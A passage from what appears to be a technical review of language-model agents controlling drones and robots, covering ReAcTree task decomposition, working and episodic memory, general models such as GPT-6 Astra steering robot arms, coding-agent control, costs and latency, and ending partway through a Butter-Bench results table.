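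On 60 simulated tasks, a conventional ReAct agent with the same skills spent 250 of its average 470 seconds hovering. QuadAgent hovered for 118 of 354 seconds. Most of the reduction in hovering came from the background work, since hovering rose to 226 seconds without it. The success rates, 78.3% and 80.0%, differed by one task.

In a real indoor arena of 10 by 25 metres, the drone reached 5.1 metres per second and avoided obstacles that were not on its map. It hovered for only about two seconds at the first goal of one mission. In another flight, a person gave it a new destination while it was flying to the first, and it changed course immediately. It later answered a question without stopping. Zhuang and colleagues present these flights as case studies and give no success rate.

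## Keeping a long household task on track

Most of the drone tasks needed only a few commands, but tidying a house can take 60 or more decisions. A ReAct agent keeps every thought, action and observation in its context, so when it starts looking for a second object, much of what the model reads is about cupboards it searched while looking for the first. The model mixes up similar sub-goals, and a false statement in an early thought stays in the context for every later decision.

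An agent is less likely to finish a longer task without error, even if its accuracy per step stays the same. If it gets each step right with probability $p$ and never corrects a mistake, it completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. At 99% per step, its chance of success falls below half at 69 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that language models do worse than this. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, then showed them one word per turn and asked for the running total. Qwen3 32B, the best model in this test, was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns.

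To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a record containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the record contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Very large models did well after a long correct record but still got worse after a faulty one. Deleting older turns helped, as did using models trained to think before answering, which stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. They also read annotated failures from ALFWorld and judged that about 48% showed a similar pattern, with earlier mistakes leading to later ones. That figure is a rough estimate because it is hard to tell which step in such a game was the first wrong one.

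### How ReAcTree divides a task

*ReAcTree* deals with the growing record by giving each sub-goal to a separate agent with a fresh context. All the agents use the same language model. Each can act or write a thought, as in ReAct, and can also split its goal. The set of possible outputs becomes

$$\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L} \cup \mathcal{E}, \qquad \mathcal{E} = \mathcal{F} \times \mathcal{L},$$

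where an output in $\mathcal{E}$ combines a control rule from $\mathcal{F}$ with a list of sub-goals in plain language. The program creates an agent for each sub-goal, and those agents can split their goals again, which produces a tree. A new agent sees its own sub-goal, its parent's goal, the names of its sibling sub-goals and the robot's current surroundings. It does not see what the other agents thought or did.

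There are three control rules, borrowed from behaviour trees:

- **Sequence** runs the sub-goals in order and stops with a failure as soon as one fails.
- **Fallback** tries them in order and stops with a success as soon as one succeeds.
- **Parallel** attempts all of them whatever happens, then reports the majority result. Despite the name, the agents run one after another.

Once an agent has split its goal, it makes no more decisions. It takes the control rule's result as its own, so it cannot look at a failure and try a different split.

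The agents share two memories. Episodic memory holds examples from earlier tasks. To build it, the developers wrote one trajectory by hand for each type of task, ran the system on the training tasks with LLaMA 3.1 70B, and split the trajectories from successful runs by sub-goal. A new agent receives up to 5,000 tokens of the examples whose sub-goals are closest in meaning to its own. Working memory covers only the current task and lists movable objects and where an agent last saw them. The program updates this list automatically, and an agent reads it with an action such as "recall location of wine".

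### Wine and juice on the coffee table

One printed trajectory shows ten agents putting a wine and a juice on the coffee table in a four-room house.

1. The top agent splits the task into moving the wine and moving the juice, under the parallel rule.
2. The wine agent splits its goal into finding the wine and putting it down, in sequence.
3. The agent that has to find the wine checks working memory, which has no record of any. It splits the search by room under the fallback rule: kitchen, living room, bedroom.
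4. The kitchen agent takes 22 actions to search the table, two fridges and eight cabinets, then reports failure. Along the way it passes some juice, which the program records.
5. The living-room agent also fails. The bedroom agent finds the wine in a cabinet and picks it up.
6. Another agent carries the wine to the living room and puts it on the coffee table.
7. The agent that has to find the juice asks working memory, learns that it is near the second fridge, and goes straight there. A final agent puts it beside the wine.

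An agent running a single ReAct loop with the same model, Qwen 2.5 72B, and the same working memory never left the kitchen. In the tree, the surrounding program keeps the list of rooms and moves on when a search fails, so searching the other rooms doesn't depend on the model following a plan it made 22 actions earlier. The bedroom agent also starts without the kitchen search in its context.

Splitting a task between agents can lead to inconsistent choices, though it didn't in this run. Both the living room and the bedroom had a coffee table. The agent holding the wine reasoned that a coffee table was likely to be in the living room and went there, and the last agent independently made the same choice. If the last agent had chosen the bedroom, the drinks would have ended up in different rooms.

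### Results on WAH-NL and ALFRED

The wine task comes from WAH-NL, a set of household requests in everyday language that runs in the VirtualHome simulator. It has 250 training tasks and 100 test tasks, most with several sub-goals spread over several rooms. ALFRED, the benchmark from which ALFWorld derives, runs in another simulator, AI2-THOR. The version used here has shorter tasks, each with one goal in one room. In both benchmarks, the agent receives a text description of what it can see, taken from the simulator's records, so the tests exclude errors in vision and movement.

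The table gives success rates on WAH-NL in percent. All four versions use episodic memory.

| Model | ReAct | ReAct with working memory | ReAcTree | ReAcTree with working memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 6 | 9 | 11 | 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10 | 13 | 18 | 37 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 8 | 16 | 21 | 30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 | 11 | 26 | 38 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 33 | 33 | 49 | 49 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 30 | 33 | 32 | 58 |
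| Qwen 2.5 72B | 26 | 31 | 48 | 61 |

The paper's main comparison, 61% with the tree against 31% without, is between two versions that both have working memory. Without working memory, the same model scored 48% and 26%. The tree did better with every model, but with LLaMA 3.1 70B and no working memory, it led by only two tasks out of 100.

Averaged over the seven models, working memory added about 3 points to ReAct and 12 to the tree. This makes sense because a single loop already has its earlier observations in context, while a new agent in the tree can learn only from working memory that a sibling went past the juice. Much of the benefit of working memory here comes from restoring information that agents lost when the task was split.

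Sinha and colleagues found that training a model to reason at length protects it from its own earlier errors. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had this kind of training, yet it still gained 16 points from the tree, so past errors are probably not the only problem in a long trajectory.

The gains were smaller on ALFRED, as expected with shorter tasks. With working memory, the tree raised Phi-4's success rate from 29.7% to 36.2% in unfamiliar rooms, and LLaMA 3.1 70B's by 4.6 points. For example, when asked to put a cooked potato slice in the fridge, the ReAct agent sliced the potato but put it in the fridge raw. The tree listed cooking as a separate sub-goal and heated the slice first.

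### Which parts matter

The developers removed each memory in turn on WAH-NL. Without episodic memory, the agents saw one fixed example, whatever the task.

| Memories | ReAct, 7B | ReAcTree, 7B | ReAct, 72B | ReAcTree, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7 | 2 | 13 | 31 |
| Working only | 6 | 1 | 18 | 47 |
| Episodic only | 10 | 18 | 26 | 48 |
| Both | 13 | 37 | 31 | 61 |

Without any memory, the tree more than doubled the success rate of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. On its own, it did not help the 7-billion-parameter model, which needed well-matched examples to learn how to split a goal. The smaller PaLM models had similarly struggled to learn ReAct from a few examples.

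The examples also complicate the comparison with ReAct. Both systems could use up to 5,000 tokens of examples, but ReAct's are whole tasks, so fewer fit and each matches the current situation less closely. Part of the tree's advantage probably comes from better examples rather than shorter contexts.

The scores depended on the fallback control rule, which sends the robot to the next room. With only the sequence rule, Qwen 2.5 72B fell from 61% to 46% and LLaMA 3.1 70B from 58% to 36%, but removing only the parallel rule changed neither score. Searching remained the hardest part. Of the 39 tasks that the best version failed, 13 were failed searches, ten had vague instructions, such as a request for two drinks, and only four came from splitting the goal badly.

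### Separate modules for planning and movement

*AtomTree* (Zhai, Sha and Li, 2026) builds a similar tree for ALFRED and separates it from motion planning. The language model (DeepSeek-V3) either splits the current goal or picks one of 12 actions, such as finding or slicing an object. Conventional software then computes a route around obstacles and follows it without consulting the model. If an action fails, control returns to the parent goal, which the model can split again using what the robot has seen, a step that ReAcTree lacks.

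| Version | Success in familiar rooms (%) | Success in new rooms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step baseline | 15.2 | 14.0 |
| With the tree | 27.2 | 24.7 |
| With tree and memory | 38.8 | 40.2 |
| With tree, memory and replanning | 41.0 | 42.4 |

Zhai and colleagues call the baseline ReAct-style, but it chooses each action without memory of earlier ones, whereas a real ReAct agent sees its whole trajectory. The 26-to-28-point gain therefore overstates the advantage over ReAct. Memory had a large effect, which is consistent with the WAH-NL results. In one example without memory, the agent washed a lettuce, moved on to the sub-goal "put the washed lettuce into the refrigerator", and planned to wash it again. Replanning added only about two points.

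On the official test, the full system completed 41.2% of tasks in new rooms, compared with 32.6% for FLARE, an earlier planner that uses labelled examples, and 43.7% for the best trained system in the comparison. Zhai and colleagues also found that planning errors caused 39% of FLARE's failures when the correct plan had at most seven steps. For longer plans the share was 69%, so better movement software would do little for those tasks.

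Planning and movement can also be divided between two language models. In *Hierarchical Prompting with Dual LLM Modules for Robotic Task and Motion Planning* (Źróbek, Pulli and colleagues, 2026), a ReAct agent decides what to pick up and describes in words where to put it, such as "to the left of the plate". A second model, whose prompt the first agent never sees, turns that description into coordinates using a list of objects, positions and sizes. By the paper's category figures, the system passed 21 of 24 scenarios (87.5%), though the stated total is 86%. It was unreliable about depth. Its positions for "behind" had a variance of 0.76 square metres, or a standard deviation of nearly 90 centimetres, which the researchers attribute mainly to errors in the vision software. They did not test a single prompt doing both jobs, and their real robot only picked things up, so the benefit of dividing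 the work is still a conjecture.

### The cost in model calls

*ReAcTree*'s developers measured the cost on 19 tasks that three versions had all completed. All three had working memory.

| Version | Decisions per task | Seconds per task | Success on all 100 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, LLaMA 70B | 60.1 | 109.1 | 33 |
| ReAcTree, LLaMA 70B | 75.2 | 198.6 | 58 |
| ReAcTree, LLaMA 8B | 78.0 | 69.9 | 30 |

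With the larger model, the tree made 25% more decisions but took 82% longer. The paper attributes the extra time to the number of decisions, but that explains only part of it, because each decision also took longer (2.6 seconds against 1.8). The amount of text per decision was about the same, so a likely reason is caching. Software can store its processing of text that hasn't changed since the last call, so adding a line to one long record takes little computation. Each new agent in the tree starts with different examples, so the model has to process several thousand tokens afresh.

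The small model with the tree nearly matched the large model without it and took about two-thirds as long. This may be the strongest argument for using the tree on a robot that has to run its model on board.

### Whether stronger models still need it

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) treats splitting a task as a trade-off. A fresh context avoids the decline in performance that comes with a long record, but each handoff loses some information. Splitting helps only beyond a certain task length, and it never helps if the decline never exceeds the loss from one handoff. A model that handles long records better should therefore need less splitting. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) supports this for question answering. With equal thinking budgets, one agent matched or beat several unless something impaired its use of the context.

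Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations. Teams tended to stop helping once a single agent scored above about 45%, and they lowered performance on a sequential planning game by 39% to 70%. Every ReAct score on WAH-NL was below that threshold, so ReAcTree's gains there fit the pattern. Kim and colleagues divided a fixed amount of computation among the agents, while ReAcTree's agents work one at a time and can use more in total, which may explain why ReAcTree improved results even though teams did worse on the planning game. The study included no robot tasks.

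Strong models still fail at very long chores. In *When Robots Do the Chores*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built simulated tasks that average nine goals and take a person more than 500 steps. Their system, HoloMind, adds planners at two levels, a map of objects, a memory of past experience and a critic. It raised the share of goal conditions met from 6% to 51% for Qwen3-VL 32B, and from under 1% to 25% for the 8B version. Zhu and colleagues conclude that structure reduces the dependence on model size. The ratio between the two models' scores did shrink, but the gap grew from about 5 percentage points to 27. Removing the critic lowered the score by 22 points and removing the upper planner lowered it by 19, while removing the memory of past experience mainly made the robot slower.

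GPT-5 with HoloMind met 59% of the conditions but completed only 16% of whole tasks, while a person controlling the simulated robot completed 67%. The researchers did not test GPT-5 without HoloMind, so how much HoloMind contributed is unknown.

In a test of a newer model on shorter tasks, by contrast, a separate planning step did not improve success. In *Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated robot arm at a table. With a separate call to divide the task into sub-tasks, it succeeded in 61.7% of attempts and took 16.5 minutes, compared with 65.0% and 13.9 minutes without the call. The difference in success is two attempts out of 60, so the only measurable effect was on time. Deleting old camera images from the context also left performance about the same, which suggests that the images were not distracting the model. Deleting them saved time, but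 the software could then reuse only about 25% of the input, down from over 95%, so the model had to process seven to eight times as many new tokens.

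## Letting the model choose the robot's movements

Most of the robots described so far moved using ready-made skills. In September and October 2026, several research groups controlled robot arms without these skills. They showed camera images to general models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and let the models choose where the gripper should go next, without first training them on robot demonstrations.

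In July 2026, Anthropic found that general models choosing a robot's movements succeeded in 0 to 5.5% of attempts on 40 simulated tasks. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites that result and reports a 22.5% success rate for Astra on a different set of tasks, higher than that of any of 40 models trained on robot data.

### One movement at a time

Zhang and colleagues used RoboDojo, a benchmark with 42 simulated tabletop tasks for a robot with two arms. An attempt runs as follows.

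1. The model receives fixed instructions about the robot, such as the height of the table and how far the arms reach. It also receives the task and a description of how the benchmark awards partial credit, but no solved example.
2. At each turn it sees three colour images, one from a camera above the table and one from each wrist. Text gives the current position, angle and opening of each gripper and the number of movement steps left. The model gets no depth measurements, so it has to judge distances from the images.
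3. It must reply with exactly one tool call. The tool `move_eef` sets a new target for either gripper or both, in metres and degrees. It includes a "note" field for what the model observes and why it is making the movement. The only other tool, `give_up`, ends the attempt.
4. Conventional software checks the target and plans the joint movements. If the target is out of reach, the robot stays still and the model receives an error message.
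5. After a movement, the next observation contains new images and the distance between the requested position and the one the gripper reached.

The model chooses one movement at a time and can make up to 100 calls. The successful pick-ups for which Zhang and colleagues report a count took 14 to 38 calls. All the text stays in the context, but the program keeps only the images from the last two turns.

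This is nearly the ReAct loop, with the note as the thought, but the tool's definition lists the target before the note. If the model fills in the fields in that order, the note explains a movement it has already chosen, although it can still influence later ones. Astra also reasons before it replies, and the saved history includes the notes but not that reasoning. The recorded reason for a movement may therefore not be why the model chose it.

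The notes can still be informative. In one test, the researchers reversed the sign of every position coordinate and asked Astra to pick up a pair of scissors. On its fourth call, Astra wrote that the scissors were ahead and slightly to the right, and moved towards them. The wrist camera then showed the near edge of the table, and Astra wrote that "the forward/back estimate was reversed". The software rejected Astra's next target as unreachable, but Astra kept correcting its movements. On call 17, it wrote that the gripper had closed on something, and lifted a few millimetres to check its hold. Two calls later, it had lifted the scissors into the air.

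Astra succeeded in four of eight such attempts, all on layouts it had solved with normal coordinates. The permitted ranges in the tool's description had also changed sign, which may have given it a clue.

### Results on RoboDojo

Astra made 50 attempts at each task, or 2,100 in total. Its competitors on the public leaderboard were vision-language-action models and world-action models, which also predict what the cameras will see next. The table gives success rates in percent for Astra and the two best of these robot-trained models.

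| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GalaxeaVLA G0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied scenes | 30.5 | 11.0 | 12.8 |
| Precision | 4.0 | 16.8 | 20.4 |
| Long tasks | 8.3 | 19.5 | 32.3 |
| Memory | 38.7 | 47.4 | 7.3 |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Average | 22.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |

Astra's first place depends on the open-ended instructions, such as arranging blocks to solve an equation. It solved 40% of those equations, and no robot-trained model solved any. Without that row, DM0.5 would lead by 23.7% to 20.4%. Astra never inserted test tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did in 59% of attempts. It built a tower of blocks in 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for GalaxeaVLA. In one attempt, it knocked the tower over while reaching for the next block.

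The comparison also slightly favours the general models, because the robot-trained ones did not receive the description of how each task is scored. The result is specific to Astra; with the same tools, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% of attempts and DeepSeek-Flash in 1.9%.

ReAct originally relied on exemplars, so Zhang and colleagues also showed Astra one successful attempt at the same task with the objects in different places. On 340 matched attempts, its success rate fell from 22.9% without the example to 17.9% when the example consisted of images and gripper positions, and to 12.9% when it was described in words. The first drop could be chance, but the second is very unlikely to be, because 52 attempts that had succeeded without the description failed with it, while only 18 changed from failure to success. The researchers suggest that Astra may have copied positions that did not fit the new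 layout, which would resemble the close copying of exemplars in the ALFWorld experiments. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) mentions another approach, RoboICL, which combines demonstrations with a lasting memory of the model's own interactions.

Zhang and colleagues also used Astra to control real robot arms, but stopped after it repeatedly gave unsafe commands and damaged equipment. Of the 33 attempts they kept, one succeeded completely. They describe these attempts as a selected sample, so one in 33 is not an estimate of Astra's success rate on real hardware.

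### Understanding the task and handling the object

In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar split with four general models on RoboColiseum, another simulated benchmark. In their loop, the model states its immediate goal, proposes one or more movements and describes the result it expects. The program carries out the best feasible proposal, and the model compares the outcome with its expectation. This resembles the ReActEval loop from the Hitachi drone study more than plain ReAct, and the stated goals and expectations show part of the model's reasoning. The model can also request depth measurements, to which the simulator adds noise.

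Each model made one attempt at each case. The scores below are the average percentage of a task's steps that the robot completed, so they are higher than success rates would be. Paimon and HiDream-O1-Embodied were the two best robot-trained models.

| Track | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Paimon | HiDream-O1-Embodied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 96.6 | 99.4 | 89.6 | 89.1 |
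| Spatial reasoning | 82.5 | 78.3 | 67.9 | 74.4 |
| General manipulation | 46.7 | 45.9 | 66.1 | 64.4 |
| Robustness | 79.3 | 80.4 | 86.5 | 79.8 |
| Overall | 76.3 | 76.0 | 77.5 | 76.9 |

Astra almost always picked the object that the instruction described. But on manipulation tasks, such as pouring, scooping and holding a pot with two hands, all four general models scored below every robot-trained model in the comparison. Huang and colleagues attribute most of these failures to a poor understanding of how to grip objects. When they gave Astra detailed advice on gripping the pot, it took the handles properly, so at least in that case, what it lacked was knowledge that could be given in words.

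A low score can also come from the details of a benchmark. All four models scored zero on stacking bowls in RoboColiseum because failed attempts to grip the rim used up their steps. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave nine general models a bowl-stacking task on a real two-armed robot, and the five strongest completed it at least 70% of the time. The bowls had thin walls, so the gripper's reading was the same whether it held a bowl or nothing. The stronger models checked whether they had a bowl by lifting slightly and looking, while the weaker ones often let go of a bowl they were holding.

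Huang and colleagues also removed parts of their loop and had Astra repeat ten simple tasks, such as picking up a block of a given colour.

| Version | Tasks completed (of 10) | Decisions per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 9 | 16.7 | 32.5 |
| No report of movement errors | 8 | 35.6 | 58.3 |
| No description of the gripper | 7 | 51.6 | 68.3 |
| No written check against the image | 8 | 43.7 | 41.4 |

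With ten tasks, a difference of one or two successes means little, but the number of decisions rose sharply each time. The test in the last row comes closer than any other in these studies to removing a thought. In the full system, Astra has to calculate and write down where the first point of its planned movement would appear in the camera image. Without that requirement, it still completed eight tasks but needed more than twice as many decisions. Removing the history had a similar effect on another task, placing a block in a box. Astra completed two of four attempts instead of all four and repeated the same failed placements, much as ReAct agents did in 2022.

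### Tasks that depend on contact

In *LLM4Robot-Bench*, Yu, Meng and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what happens once the gripper touches something. They built 16 household tasks for real arms, with matching copies in simulation, and sorted them by the kind of contact required. Astra attempted each task three times in each setting.

| What the task requires | Tasks | Successes in simulation | Successes on real arms |
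|---|---|---|---|
| Gripping in a suitable place and aligning | 5 | 10 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Controlling force during one continuous contact | 7 | 10 of 21 | 10 of 21 |
| Controlling force and changing grip partway | 4 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

On the real arms, Astra always succeeded at nesting cups, moving a flower and pouring marbles from one cup to another. It never pulled the cap off a marker or lifted a piece of jelly. Unscrewing a bottle cap requires the gripper to turn, let go and take hold again, and the cap slipped or the robot dropped it. Alignment caused failures as well as contact. Astra never managed to hang a hat, a task in the easiest group, because it could not line up the hat's opening with the hook.

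Overall, Astra succeeded in 45.8% of real attempts and 41.7% of simulated ones. Ten of the 16 tasks had the same number of successes in both settings. This is encouraging for testing in simulation, but Astra failed every attempt at seven of those ten tasks, so they give little information about finer differences between the settings.

Astra had three cameras in these tests but no depth images or force sensors. It could control force only by setting targets for position and gripper opening, then observing the result. In simulation, each reply consisted of those targets, so the loop had ReAct's actions and observations but didn't require a thought. On the real arms, Astra worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and chose when to request new images.

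It is hard to tell from this study alone how much of the trouble comes from the model and how much from its sensory input. *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) suggests that sensory input matters. In a simulated task of fitting a nut over a peg, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in all 100 attempts, compared with 80 for a program written by human experts and at most nine for three earlier systems that also used language models. Claude had access to the robot's force readings and wrote programs that used them during insertion. A program can react to resistance many times a second, while a model that sets one target at a time receives that information only after the movement.

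*GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision--Tactile--Language--Action Models* (2026) adds the missing touch readings to Astra's input at each turn. Astra also uses a fixed summary of expert demonstrations that it prepares in advance, so the system now relies on demonstration data.

### Writing programs for the arm

OpenRUA gives a coding agent a terminal on the robot's computer, documentation for the ROS 2 software and a few sample programs. The agent, usually Claude Code running Opus 5, saves camera images as files, writes programs to measure distances and move the arm, runs them and reads the results. It decides when to look and how much to do before looking again, instead of following a prescribed order of thought, action and observation. In about half of its attempts, it wrote a program that used sensor readings to adjust or stop a movement. Its programs and notes stay on the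 computer, where a person can read them.

In simulation, this agent succeeded in 99.0% of 700 attempts on CaP-Bench, which includes the nut task, and 87.0% of 800 attempts on LIBERO-PRO, which changes object positions or the task itself to catch robots that have memorised their training. On the six parts of LIBERO-PRO with published scores for π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model, the agent averaged 91.8% and π0.5 averaged 12.8%. GPT-6 Astra also did well through the same interface, scoring 69.0% on one of the harder parts, compared with 72.5% for Opus 5.

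The results on RoboCasa365, a set of 50 kitchen tasks, were more mixed. OpenRUA succeeded in 39.4% of 500 attempts. Chu and colleagues emphasise that it did as well on unfamiliar combinations of steps (28.1%) as on familiar ones (26.3%), while a robot-trained model called RLDX-1 fell from 21.3% to 5.0%. But in the same table, a version of another robot-trained model, GR00T N1.5, that had prior experience on the benchmark scored 42.1% on the unfamiliar combinations and 51.1% overall, so robot training does not always fail outside familiar tasks.

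Some of OpenRUA's failures came from the benchmarks. In 14 attempts to open a drawer, the agent pulled it out by 62 to 136 millimetres and stopped, but the scoring program required more than 140. About a quarter of the 413 failures the researchers examined were plain mistakes by the agent, such as letting go of an object before the arm had arrived.

### Combining a general model with a trained one

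Two studies from October 2026 compared general models, robot-trained models and combinations of them on the same tasks.

In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) used a simulated SO-101, an arm whose parts cost about $120 to $150. The tasks include putting objects in a bin and placing one object between two others. He trained nine robot models on 3,629 demonstrations and compared the second-best, Galaxea 0.5, with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 60 attempts. Sol either gave one movement command at a time or wrote programs in the harness that Si and colleagues had tested with Astra. In another version, Sol's programs could use Galaxea 0.5 for grasping.

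Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RobotAgentBench*, used a simulated wheeled household robot, with 30 attempts at each task. Their score averages five abilities, including handling objects, working out what needs doing and recovering from failures. It measures partial progress, so the two columns are not comparable. The general model was Astra, and the robot-trained one was InternVLA-A1.5, the best of the 11 they tested.

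| What controls the arm | SO-101 Bench: success (%) | RobotAgentBench: average score |
|---|---|---|
| Robot-trained model alone | 53 | 18.0 |
| General model, one movement at a time | 35 | – |
| General model instructing the robot-trained one | – | 26.4 |
| General model writing programs | 67 | 31.0 |
| Programs that can call the robot-trained model | 85 | 48.5 |

The combination did best in both studies. In RobotAgentBench, Astra's program would bring the gripper close to an object and then let InternVLA-A1.5 complete the grasp. Using Astra only to give instructions helped much less, because the robot-trained model still had to carry out every movement. On its own, InternVLA-A1.5 coped better with disturbances, such as someone moving the coffee machine while the robot was pouring beans into it, scoring 44.2 compared with 27.1 for Astra's programs. The gap may reflect how quickly each can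 react, though most of the other robot-trained models scored about 10 or less.

Sol grasped poorly when it used single commands. It put a lone object in the bin in one of 12 attempts and never succeeded with four objects. Galaxea 0.5 could grasp but had trouble with unfamiliar objects and planning. When the robot had to rotate an object to fit it into a gap, no robot-trained model succeeded more than 17% of the time on the full benchmark, while the combination reached 75%.

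On Hickok's real arm, the combination succeeded in 29 of 45 attempts and Galaxea 0.5 alone in 24, a difference that could be due to chance. Mao and colleagues also ran Astra's programs on real robots, without the robot-trained model, for a subset of their tasks. The average score fell only from 34.2 in simulation to 31.9. The systems were still far from completing whole household jobs. On open-ended requests such as preparing for guests, the best combination scored 15.4 out of 100 in simulation, and no robot-trained model alone scored more than 2.0.

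### Time and cost

A simulator usually pauses while the model thinks, as it did for OpenRUA and SO-101 Bench, so success rates in simulation don't reflect the wait. Leet and colleagues measured the wait on real robot arms. They gave each model 20 attempts at six tasks, with a limit of 40 actions per attempt. The table shows the average time and model cost per completed subtask, such as putting one of three objects in a safe. Both figures include the time or money spent on failures, and every model used its "high" reasoning setting.

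| Model | Minutes per subtask | Cost per subtask |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, fastest service | 1.1 | $4.51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.7 | $1.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard service | 1.9 | $1.67 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.2 | $0.38 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 8.5 | $0.97 |

The safe task has four subtasks, so at these rates Astra would need about eight minutes and $7 to store three objects and close the lid. Leet and colleagues also describe a study by Jia and colleagues in which Astra could write programs as well as set positions. Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight set-ups on real arms, but it took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars.

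Programs and trained skills reduce the cost. Hickok's combination of Sol and Galaxea 0.5 cost about 24 cents per simulated attempt, compared with 31 cents for Sol's programs without Galaxea 0.5. On the real arm, the combination's median attempt took 197 seconds, compared with 38 seconds for Galaxea 0.5 alone.

Longer thinking seems to help, at least for some models. In Leet and colleagues' tests, Opus 5.5 scored 38.2% for partial progress at its high reasoning setting and 48.3% at the next setting up. But a robot arm has to hold its position while the model thinks. Gemini 4 Argon sometimes left an arm stretched out for so long that its motors overheated, which ended the attempt.

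For movements that need continuous control, the model can write the controller in advance. Zhang and colleagues had Astra do this for two simulated robot hands at a piano, which needed new joint positions every 0.05 seconds. After 32 practice runs, its program played "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" with an accuracy score (F1) of 0.90, compared with 0.89 for a controller trained by reinforcement learning. When they moved the tune up by two semitones without letting Astra revise the program, the score fell to 0.68.

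### Reasoning inside robot-trained models

Other developers start from a model trained on robot data and teach it to write thoughts. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes Google's version, which later models have succeeded. When asked to sort clothes by colour, the model writes a thought such as "move gripper to the left so that it is closer to the clothes". The same model then turns that thought into movements, looks at the scene and writes another thought. As in ReAct, a person can read the thoughts and see what the robot is about to do.

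Google tested this model with its thinking switched on and off. On tasks with several steps, thinking brought a "sizable improvement" in how far the robot got. The researchers explain that turning a long request directly into movements is hard, and that a thought splits the work into two easier parts: turning the request into a short step, then turning that step into a movement. However, switching off thoughts in a model that learned to use them may lower its performance more than never training it to write them. The test therefore shows that this model relies on its thoughts, but not that every robot model needs them.

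*ThinkingVLA* (2026) describes a model that reasons in both words and images before it acts. In simulation and on real robots, it did better than versions with only one kind of reasoning. Here too, the full chain of reasoning slows the robot down, so the model was also trained to act without it. The paper suggests reasoning only at complex or uncertain steps, which is the idea behind ReAct's sparse thoughts.

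*Fast-ThinkAct* (2026) shortens the reasoning to a few internal steps, which the model can convert into words if needed. Six steps worked best. One was too few, and 30 or 100 made performance worse. The researchers think the extra steps may add redundant or noisy information. *Thinking in Text and Images* (2026) points out a further problem for systems that draw pictures of what they intend to do. If the scene changes, the picture is out of date, but the robot may keep following it.

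### Whether general models will replace robot training or supervise it

Leet and colleagues take their title from an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued that general methods with more computing power tend to overtake specialised ones. They found that the best score on their tasks doubled every 53.9 days between July and October 2026, while the lowest cost per subtask fell from $2.36 to $0.38. They suggest that general models may one day match specialised ones. Astra's first place on RoboDojo and OpenRUA's results on LIBERO-PRO support this, since in both a model without robot demonstrations beat models that had them.

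The trend is too short to support a strong conclusion. The best score is already 48.4%, so one more doubling would bring it close to the maximum of 100%. The score also counts partial progress, and an instance of Astra graded the videos, including those of Astra's own attempts. Leet and colleagues tested no robot-trained models, which are also improving quickly. On the RoboDojo leaderboard, DM0 succeeds in 0.05% of attempts and its successor DM0.5 in 19.3%. GalaxeaVLA's success rate rose from 3.0% to 14.9% between versions.

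Alternatively, general models may supervise robot-trained ones, leaving them the fast movements they were trained to make. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), from the robotics company Galbot, describes a loop in which the vision-language-action model π0.5 proposes a sequence of 50 small steps. Astra either approves the first one to 15 of them or replaces them with a short correction of its own, then observes the scene again. In the paper's RoboDojo runs, 85.6% of the steps came from π0.5 and 14.4% from Astra.

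Supervision works only as well as the model being supervised. On RoboCasa365, a system in which GPT-5.5 directed RLDX-1 succeeded in 61.0% of attempts on familiar combinations of steps, compared with 26.3% for OpenRUA. On unfamiliar combinations, its success rate fell to 13.8%, about half of OpenRUA's. Hickok's system avoided such a large drop by handing over only the grasp. It succeeded in 85% of attempts with objects from the training data and 80% with new kinds of objects.

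The results of late 2026 favour supervision wherever a suitable robot-trained model exists. But Galaxea 0.5 needed more than 18 hours of demonstrations and 36 hours of training on four processors before it could grasp for Sol. That much preparation is reasonable for a movement that a robot will repeat thousands of times. For a one-off job that needs neither a delicate touch nor a quick reaction, a general model that takes several minutes and costs a few dollars may be the better choice.

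## Physical failures, delay and safety

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models by having them control a small wheeled robot at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in real settings. The robot has a camera, a laser scanner and a tray, but no arms. At each step of a ReAct-style loop, the model looked at the latest images, reasoned, and called one tool, for example to drive a set distance, turn, go to a point on the map, send a message or wait. Conventional software built the map and avoided obstacles, so the results mainly reflect the models' decisions.

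Six models made five attempts at each of six tasks. For comparison, three people used a web page to steer the robot with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the office layout beforehand.

| Task | What counts as success | Best model (%) | Average of six models (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Drive to the exit and find the delivered packages | 100 | 63 | 100 |
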